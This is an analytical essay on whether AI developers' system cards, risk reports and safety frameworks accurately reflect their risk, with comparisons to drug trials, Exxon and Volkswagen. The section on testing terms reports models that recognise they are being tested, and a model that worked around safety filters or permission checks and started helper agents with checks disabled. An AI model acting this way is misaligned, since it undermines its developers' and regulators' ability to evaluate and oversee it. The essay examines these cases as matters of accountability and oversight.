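# How reliable system cards and safety filings are as evidence of an AI developer's risk

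## What developers publish, what they file and what they know

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its models or products, usually on the day of release. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what dangers the developer found and what safeguards it added. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model, and Google publishes similar reports under the older name "model cards". Developers also give safety records to regulators, many of which stay confidential.

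Customers, journalists and legislators rely on these documents because they have little other evidence. The company keeps the full test results and the arguments that preceded a release private. But the developer is writing about itself and has a product to sell. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the card describes the danger accurately, and whether it matches what the company believes.

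### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every machine-learning model with a record of one or two pages. They suggested nine headings: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They had narrow tools in mind, and their two sample cards describe a smile detector for photographs and a toxic-comment detector. Their main demand was that developers break results down by group, for instance by age and sex together, because a good average can hide serious failures on darker-skinned women. None of the headings was for weapons or for models that work against their operators. The card was meant to disclose basic facts, and companies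 did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Developers began to describe systems as well as models because a model does little by itself, and people use it inside a product with filters, instructions and tools. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising this idea as "system-level transparency", on the argument that risk arises from the whole chain of data, model and product. Meta later published 22 system cards for the ranking and recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. The terms are still not used consistently. Microsoft calls its equivalent a Transparency Note, and in February 2026 Anthropic corrected a stray "model card" to "system card" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

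Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show why the distinction matters. They are the same model, with identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with filters that block dangerous work in biology and computer security, and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, which has looser filters. A reader would learn little about the danger of either product from a description of the model alone, since it would apply equally to both.

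The cards have also become much longer. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a set of exercises for software testers by Workroom Productions, gives the length of the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 as six pages. The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 had 212 pages, according to ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319, by the count in the online review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

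Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is back down to about 210 pages and gives a fair idea of what fills them. It has chapters on:

- catastrophic risks, meaning chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misaligned models in high-stakes settings;
- skill at cyberattacks;
- the handling of harmful requests;
- safety when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools;
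- alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends;
- the model's own welfare;
- general capabilities.

Each chapter alternates between measurements and conclusions. In the biology tests, for example, experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help and scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set in advance as the threshold for a notable result. From this and other evidence, the company concluded that the model might well help people with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel one. Staff reached this conclusion by weighing mixed evidence rather than applying a formula, and Anthropic holds it "with some uncertainty".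 The company ran most of the card's tests in-house.

### Other safety documents

Anthropic set the thresholds in that example in its safety framework, a standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. (Anthropic calls this framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and keeps a second one to show how it complies with Californian and European rules.) The system card applies the policy to one model, while a periodic risk report covers the whole company. The developer writes all of these documents, as well as the safety filings it sends to regulators, some of which the law requires.

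| Document | Main reader | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public, customers, researchers | With a release | One model or product |
| Safety framework | The public, regulators, the company's own staff | Standing policy, revised from time to time | The company's rules for all its models |
| Risk report | The public, often with passages removed | Every few months | All the company's models and safeguards together |
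| Safety filing | A regulator, often in confidence | On a legal schedule or after an incident | A model, an incident or the company's risks in summary |

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages. That edition covers a model more capable than Mythos 5 that had no system card because Anthropic had not released it. Public versions of the reports can be incomplete. For example, Anthropic removed an appendix from its February 2026 report and marked where it had been.

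The documents also depend on one another. Anthropic writes each new card as an update to the latest risk report, describing what the new model changes and relying on the report for the rest of the argument. On alignment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm remains low "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Someone who reads only the card gets the conclusion without most of the reasoning. Any mistake in the report also carries over to every later card that builds on it.

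### The danger, the company's view and the public account

Outsiders cannot see two things behind these documents. The first is the risk position, which is the danger that a developer's models and practices actually pose, given the safeguards in place. Even the developer can only estimate this from tests, monitoring and incidents. The second is the internal assessment, which is what the company's staff and decision-makers conclude about the danger, as their records show. The published or filed account can be wrong because the internal assessment misjudges the danger or because the account misstates the assessment.

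A reporting gap is a difference between a developer's internal assessment and what it publishes or files. For example, a developer's biology team might write in a memo that a new model can walk a novice through most of the steps for making a known toxin. If the executives accept the memo, but the system card published two weeks later describes the model's help in this area as limited, there is a reporting gap.

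A knowledge gap is a difference between a developer's internal assessment of its risk and the actual risk. For example, a second developer might test how well a model can break into computer networks. The model succeeds on 10% of the tasks, the staff conclude in good faith that the danger is low, and the card accurately reports both the figure and the conclusion. An outside team then gives the same model better tools and more time, and it succeeds on 60%. Although the card was honest, everyone who relied on it, including the company, underestimated the danger.

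If danger could be measured on a single scale, the arithmetic would be simple:

published account − risk position = (published account − internal assessment) + (internal assessment − risk position)

The first bracket is the reporting gap and the second is the knowledge gap. The two can add up or cancel out. If staff overrate a danger and the people who edit the card tone down the description, the published account may be close to the truth. An outside test will then seem to confirm it, even though the company did not publish what it believed. An accurate card is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it seems.

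Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a lapse that comes close to a real gap in the company's knowledge. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were not running on about 133 million conversations by the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the lapse and later revised its earlier risk rating for biological weapons, though to nothing worse than "low". During those eleven months, Anthropic could have described its filters as it understood them and still been wrong about where they ran.

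Reporting gaps can occur without any intent to deceive. Some are mistakes. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model, and corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. Other gaps occur because a test result arrives after the text is final, or because a summary reduces a page of doubts in a memo to one confident line. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full account of how a filter works would help people get around it. People within a company may also disagree about the risk. If the biology team is worried and the executives are not, a card that reflects the executives' conclusion will differ from the biology team's assessment.

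Developers can also publish risk ratings that are deliberately more cautious than the evidence requires. Anthropic, for example, writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help a novice make a known weapon, and that it treats such models as if they could.

### Four terms from testing

How large the knowledge gap is depends mostly on the tests, whose weaknesses are a subject of their own. Four terms come up constantly.

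The checkpoint tested may not be the one released. A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi notes that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one released. In that case the outside test, if anything, overstated what the released model could do.

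Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it could answer the questions. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which had not been trained to refuse.

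Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

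Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, often before a public release and sometimes without one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm can arise even from a model that no outsider uses, and that testing models one at a time therefore cannot establish whether a company is safe. Some system cards do cover internal use. Anthropic monitored its staff's work with Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model had worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or had started helper agents with such checks switched off.

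### What can test a card

Readers need outside evidence to judge how good a system card is. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or enough information to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The available kinds of outside evidence help fill different gaps.

Economic theory and the record of other industries that report on their own safety suggest how developers in general are likely to behave, but they can't show whether a particular card is misleading. Studies of the cards themselves provide more specific evidence. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for instance, lets readers compare several developers' cards and look for gaps in their reporting. Such a gap is a real omission, but the text doesn't show whether the company withheld a result or never ran the test. Comparing a card with what the same company told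 a regulator or its investors is a more direct check, because two accounts of the same facts should agree.

Outside tests and real incidents also provide evidence of a developer's risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR and Frontier Design. If a test or incident contradicts a system card, something was wrong with the card, but the contradiction alone does not show whether the company was mistaken or withheld information.

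Telling those apart requires seeing the internal assessment. Court cases, subpoenas and employees who speak out have made parts of such records public, usually late. An auditor with access can see them sooner. When METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems, records and staff, could go further and observe the assessment as staff develop it, before anyone drafts the card.

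## What theory and other industries suggest about self-reported risk

Few readers of a system card will see the internal assessment behind it, so they have to judge the card partly by what they know of other organisations that report on their own dangers. Economists have studied when a seller with private information will reveal it, and sociologists have studied how organisations come to overlook their own risks. In a few industries, outsiders have compared what a company told the public with its private data or data held by regulators.

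### How much a reassuring card should reassure

A reassuring system card is evidence of low risk only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to publish it if the risk were high. If the company would publish the same conclusions either way, readers learn nothing about the risk, however long the card is.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models pose a high risk and the other 80 a low one. Developers publish reassuring cards for 90% of the low-risk models, which makes 72 cards. (The other 10% get less reassuring cards because of an ambiguous test or plain caution.) Developers also publish reassuring cards for 60% of the high-risk models, either because their tests missed the danger or because they played it down, which makes another 12. Since 12 of the 84 reassuring cards describe high-risk models, someone who reads a reassuring card should lower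 their estimate of the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 14%.

Now suppose that outside checks cut the share of high-risk models that get a reassuring card from 60% to 10%. Only 2 of the 74 reassuring cards would then be for high-risk models, so the chance that a model with such a card is high-risk falls to about 3%. The card could have the same wording in both cases, but the reader can trust it more with outside checks because they would probably have stopped a false one.

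The general rule is:

odds of high risk after reading = odds before × (chance of such a card if risk is high ÷ chance of such a card if risk is low)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds of high risk start at 1 to 4. Without checks, the ratio is 60/90, which lowers the odds to 1 to 6, or one chance in seven. With checks, the ratio is 10/90, which lowers the odds to 1 to 36.

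A company's admissions of risk should change a reader's estimate much more than its reassurances, because a company with a safe model seldom has reason to admit to risk. In the unchecked case, developers publish worrying cards for 8 of the 20 high-risk models and 8 of the 80 low-risk ones, so a worrying card raises the chance that a model is high-risk from 20% to 50%.

The 60% also combines dangers that developers miss with dangers that they conceal, and the remedy depends on the share of each. Suppose developers miss the danger in 50% of high-risk models, publishing reassuring cards in good faith, and knowingly conceal it in another 10%. Perfect candour would then lower the reader's 14% only to about 12%, because most of the false reassurance comes from weak tests. If developers instead missed the danger in 10% of high-risk models and concealed it in another 50%, candour alone would lower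 the chance to 3%.

Nor does a second reassuring document add much if the company wrote both from the same internal assessment.

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers. Economic theory offers one reason to hope that concealment is rare.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller with private information will reveal all of it even if no law requires it. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, explains Grossman's version using a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. Only the manager knows the firm's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager may stay silent but cannot lie.

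If all managers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 1/2. But then every manager whose firm was worth more than 1/2 would gain by proving it. Buyers would realise that the remaining firms were worth between 0 and 1/2, and would pay only 1/4 for them. Managers with firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would then disclose too, the price of the remaining firms would drop to 1/8, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with every manager disclosing except perhaps the manager of a worthless firm, who has nothing to gain either way.

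To prove this, suppose managers stay silent when their firms are worth less than v*. Buyers will pay the average value of all silent firms for any one of them. A manager whose firm is worth exactly v* must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so v* must equal the average of all values from 0 to v*. That average is v*/2, so v* must be zero.

If the same logic applied to AI safety, the developer with the best test results would publish them, the developer with the next best results would do the same to avoid looking worse than it was, and soon only the most dangerous models would have no published results. If a system card had no section on biological weapons, readers could then infer that the model was dangerous in that area.

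According to Jiang, the argument assumes that the manager always has the information, the market knows this, disclosure costs nothing, and anything the manager discloses is true.

Jiang notes that readers can treat silence as the worst possible news only when disclosure is free. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when it has a cost. If proving the firm's value costs 0.1, a manager at the threshold v* gets v* − 0.1 by disclosing and v*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when v* = 0.2, so the bottom fifth of firms stay silent. Buyers pay the average value of these firms, 0.1, for each of them, so firms worth less than 0.1 get more than they are worth.

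Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers withhold some information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not harm the business, because investors cannot tell whether a manager has it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

The effect is large even when most managers are informed. Take the firm worth between 0 and 1 again, and suppose that only half of managers have learned the value of their firms. Silent firms are now a mixture of uninformed ones, worth 1/2 on average, and informed ones with bad news. If q is the share of informed managers, the threshold solves the equation

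q(v*)² + 2(1 − q)v* − (1 − q) = 0

With q at 50%, informed managers hide any value below about 0.41. With q at 90%, they still hide anything below about 0.24, so even a little doubt about whether the company knows lets it withhold a good deal of bad news.

### Where AI developers depart from the theory

Dye's problem arises whenever a system card omits a result that the company may or may not have. But if a company's safety framework commits it to running a particular test before each release, readers know that a result ought to exist, and its absence should worry them. The same is true of popular benchmarks that every developer runs. The unravelling argument has some force in these cases, and it would have more if a rule required developers to list all the tests they ran.

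AI developers also choose what to find out. The managers in these models either have the information or don't, but a developer can decline to run a test whose result might be awkward, and then it has nothing to conceal. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) raises the related question of whether sellers will test too little when they have to pay for the testing. If ignorance gives a developer an advantage in reporting, some knowledge gaps that look innocent may be deliberate.

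The assumption that disclosures must be true fits AI developers worst. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they generally can't test a version the company never released or check how it monitors its own staff. A conclusion that the overall risk is "low" is even harder to check, because it rests on judgement. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it can't be checked and carries no penalty for lying, and they have separate models for statements where lying does carry a penalty. A system card probably contains both kinds, since an outright lie could lead to legal trouble or a leak, while choosing a favourable adjective would not.

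An honest company may also have good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of a biology test might help someone make a weapon, and training methods are trade secrets. These reasons make it easier for a less honest company to withhold information too.

The theory also assumes that the sender knows what the audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) examines what happens when the sender is unsure of the audience's preferences. System cards have such an audience. A security firm may see a model's skill at breaking into networks as a reason to buy it, while a regulator may see it as a reason to intervene. Because these readers share no single ranking from good news to bad, the chain of disclosures has no obvious place to start.

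Finally, readers have to penalize developers for leaving information out, and some evidence suggests that they don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Of these, 498 had a card of some kind, and 376 had material specifically about safety. But the safety sections often consisted of broad warnings, without the test procedures or observed failures that would let a reader check them. How much a card contained about safety and governance depended largely on who had made the model and had almost no relation to the number of downloads.

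Chae and colleagues' finding is weak evidence about companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose system cards are far more detailed and whose customers include governments and banks. They also measured disclosure by counting keywords, which is a crude method. Still, if users rewarded careful documentation, the best-documented models would probably be more popular, and the researchers found no sign of this.

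The unravelling argument therefore justifies suspicion when a developer omits a result that readers know it has, that outsiders could check, and that it could publish with little downside. Most of what a company knows about its models fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### How organisations mislead without lying

Even if developers have only weak incentives to mislead, as some people argue, their documents can be badly wrong. Two ideas from sociology explain how this can happen when everyone in an organisation is honest.

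Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had argued against launching at such a low temperature. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the argument.

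Vaughan blamed the way large organisations handle information, which can leave the people at the top with a false picture even if nobody hides anything. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Specialists work separately and write in technical language, and doubts get lost as each layer of management summarises for the layer above. Regulators depend on the organisation for most of what they know. Damage to the seals on earlier flights had also come to seem normal, because those shuttles had returned safely.

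Something similar could happen in an AI company. Suppose a tester records that a model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks and that the software crashed in a third of the attempts. The team's report gives the 12% and mentions the crashes in an appendix. A summary for executives says the model performed poorly, and the system card concludes that the risk is low. Each writer has summarised the previous document fairly, but the system card omits the most important fact about the test, which is that crashes may have lowered the score.

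The example also shows that a developer may not have a single internal assessment. The executives who approve the card believe it, so comparing it with their view would reveal no reporting gap, but comparing it with the tester's notes would. Asking executives to swear that a card reflects what they believe would therefore catch deliberate deception but miss structural secrecy.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal policies, departments and procedures because governments, professions and the public expect them. These formal structures earn the organisation support whether or not they improve its work. When official procedures get in the way of daily business, staff keep them on paper but work differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because people inside and outside the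 organisation assume good faith and avoid looking too closely.

Governments, customers and employees now expect every leading AI developer to have a safety framework, so a company would gain from publishing one even if its engineers seldom used it. The framework might require a safety review before a model is used inside the company, but teams facing deadlines might start using the model first and complete the review form afterwards. A system card could then truthfully report that the review took place without mentioning that the model was already in use.

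Neither theory shows that any particular AI company behaves this way, and testing each requires different evidence. An investigator would look for structural secrecy in successive drafts and summaries of the same result, and for decoupling by comparing dated records of decisions with the written procedure. Changes to the published frameworks are also relevant to decoupling, but they show only the written commitments. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were not running on contractors' conversations. This lapse fits structural secrecy better than decoupling, since the company says it had not noticed. An outsider who saw only the published policy could not have told which explanation applied.

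### Private records beside public ones

Medicine has the best data on how much public accounts differ from private ones. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how they will measure success, and submit the raw results. The companies and their researchers then decide what to send to medical journals. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published.

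Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used those files to check the journals. They looked for a journal article on each of the 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials included 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
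|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 74 trials, 51 appeared in journals, and 48 of those (94%) looked successful. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) successful. Eleven articles presented a disappointing trial as positive. In all of these trials, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable finding. The average benefit over a placebo, on a standard statistical scale, was also 32% higher in the journals (0.41) than in the FDA's data (0.31).

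These counts can be used in the earlier calculation. Successful trials led to positive articles 97% of the time (37 of 38), and unsuccessful or questionable trials led to them 31% of the time (11 of 36). Positive articles were therefore informative but far from conclusive. Of the 48 positive articles, 11 (23%) described trials that the FDA had not judged positive.

The FDA had judged 22 of the 23 unpublished trials negative or questionable, so anyone who assumed that an unpublished trial had gone badly would have been right almost every time. But most doctors had no list of the trials, so they could not tell that any were missing. This is close to the situation Dye described, and a public register largely removes it.

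Turner and colleagues could not establish who was responsible. Companies and researchers may not have submitted the articles, or journals may have rejected them. The data show a large difference between two accounts of the same trials but don't establish anyone's intentions.

Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 others, 7 (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts 4 of 37 for the older drugs, while the table above has 3 of 36.) The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

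All eight trials that still failed the comparison came from two of the four drugs. Six were never published. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which handled patient dropouts differently and reached a positive result.

Between the two groups of drugs, journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and in 2007 Congress required registration and reporting of results for many trials. Turner and colleagues think it is reasonable to credit these changes with much of the improvement. They add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect, and that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines for non-reporting uncollected. The follow-up covered only 30 trials of four drugs, too few to separate the causes.

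Exxon's climate research allows a comparison with records that a company kept for itself. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature forecast they could find in the company's available internal documents and scientific papers. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed.

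Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were consistent with the measured temperatures, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost exactly what academic and government models predicted in the same period. The knowledge gap between the company and outside researchers was therefore small.

The company's public statements expressed more doubt than its scientists' forecasts. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, described climate projections as resting on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, although an internal projection from 1982 had implied a difference of 1.3°C. The scientists' forecasts had a margin of error of about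 21%, small enough to rule out zero human-caused warming, but a 1988 memo described a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions".

Exxon did not keep all of its climate research secret, since five of the twelve documents were scientific papers that anyone could read. The contrast is largely between what its scientists wrote and what its executives said in public. The scientists' forecasts were not quite the company's internal assessment, although staff did brief senior management on them. ExxonMobil denies misleading people. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in those companies. Their temperature comparisons can be checked against public data, but their conclusion about the company's conduct depends more on which statements they chose to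 compare and on an archive that may be incomplete.

Volkswagen gave its regulator false evidence. A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model, and it gets one largely through its own laboratory tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised when a car was being tested, partly from the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls in full during tests and turned them down on the road.

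Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit. The road tests showed that something was wrong with the certificates but could not show why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

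Volkswagen's software resembles a language model with evaluation awareness, since both behave differently when they detect a test. But Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to do this. A language model can learn to do it during training without anyone at the company intending it, and its developer may be as badly misled as the regulator. A gap between test results and behaviour in use would therefore be much weaker evidence of fraud at an AI company than it was at Volkswagen.

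### How far the comparisons carry over

Exxon and Volkswagen are famous because something went wrong. A carmaker whose certificates matched its road tests gets far less attention, so a list of scandals can't show how many companies reported honestly. The scandals do show that reassuring documents can accompany serious danger, so the 60% in the opening example should not be zero, but they can't help anyone choose between 60% and 6%. They may also understate how common concealment is, since successful concealment leaves no scandal to study.

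The antidepressant research has much less of this problem, because Turner and colleagues counted every qualifying trial of the drugs they studied, whether the results were good or bad. But they covered only approved drugs from one class, and in their follow-up they note that researchers found less bias in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety. These limits make 31% unreliable as an estimate of how often an AI developer will present a bad result as a good one.

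The comparison is also hard to use because AI risks are harder to measure. People largely agree on how to measure nitrogen oxides, temperatures and scores on a depression scale, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model could help a novice build a weapon. Nor can anybody safely test this in the real world, the way a road test checks a car's emissions. Honest experts can read the same results and disagree about whether the risk is low, which gives developers more room to interpret results favourably and makes it harder to prove that they did.

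It is also less obvious which way an AI developer would want to err. A drug company gains when its drug looks effective, and a carmaker gains when its engines look clean. An AI developer wants its model to look safe, but it also wants customers and investors to think the model is powerful, and the same test result may affect both impressions. Some developers publish results that look bad for them. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports virology scores above the company's own threshold. Selective reporting may therefore be less consistent in AI than it was in medicine, with companies disclosing dangerous capabilities that make their models look powerful but saying less about failures of their own safeguards.

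Outsiders can buy access to a released AI model and test it within days, an advantage over doctors in the 1990s, who could not rerun a drug trial. But the FDA had the protocols and raw data for every trial, and no regulator is known to have such complete records of an AI developer's tests. Testing released models also covers only part of a developer's risk, since outsiders can't buy access to models that the company uses only internally.

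The most important difference may be what the companies know. Exxon's forecasts were about as good as anyone's, and some people at Volkswagen knew exactly what their software did. In both cases, the company's files eventually revealed the truth. But AI developers are often unsure what their models can do, so a complete set of internal records might show only that the company made the same mistake as its readers.

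## Studies of the published documents

Anyone can download a system card or a safety framework, so researchers can study them without the developer's cooperation. Some compare successive versions of a document to see whether the developer pointed out what had changed. Others check documents against a list of facts that a careful reader would need.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

If a developer loosens its safety framework and then reports in a system card that a new model complies with it, readers who missed the change will feel more reassured than they should.

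*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. The collection has 43 framework files and 9 related documents, but no system cards. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, involving 710 commitments, in full.

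In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether it says "must" or "may". Descriptions of standing practice ("we test every model") count as the strongest kind. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is responsible, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what must follow from a result. Rewording that changes none of these is not material.

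Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and gave it one of three labels:

- Announced, if someone who read only the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's 2026 changelog, for instance, states that its response to a "high" risk went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
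- Partly announced, if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog has only a line about "adjusting the update cadence".
- Silent, if the account gives no sign of the change. OpenAI had undertaken to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In the next version only an optional clause on outside evaluation remained, and OpenAI covered the change in none of its changelog's twelve items.

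The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways because people can disagree about whether a vague mention is enough:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is 57% if the partly announced ones are included (the strict rate) and 24% if they are not (the lenient rate).

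| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
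| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so they have no rate.

Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. A single line in a changelog may cover a whole section, and splitting that section into more commitments makes the line look less complete. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

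Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic's account of its move to version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet it missed or only partly identified 58 of the 86 changes. Developers who listed more separate items tended to leave less out, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete form is a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its smaller revisions. The one Zhu traced showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose summaries alone would have left two unclear. But readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter.

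### Which changes go unannounced

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If each addition counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that loosened a framework falls to about 48%. A framework can lose old commitments and still require more of the company overall, and a count of changes can't show whether the new commitments make up for the lost ones.

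Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. By Zhu's statistical test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the test treats the changes as independent when they come from only eight documents, so the real uncertainty is greater.

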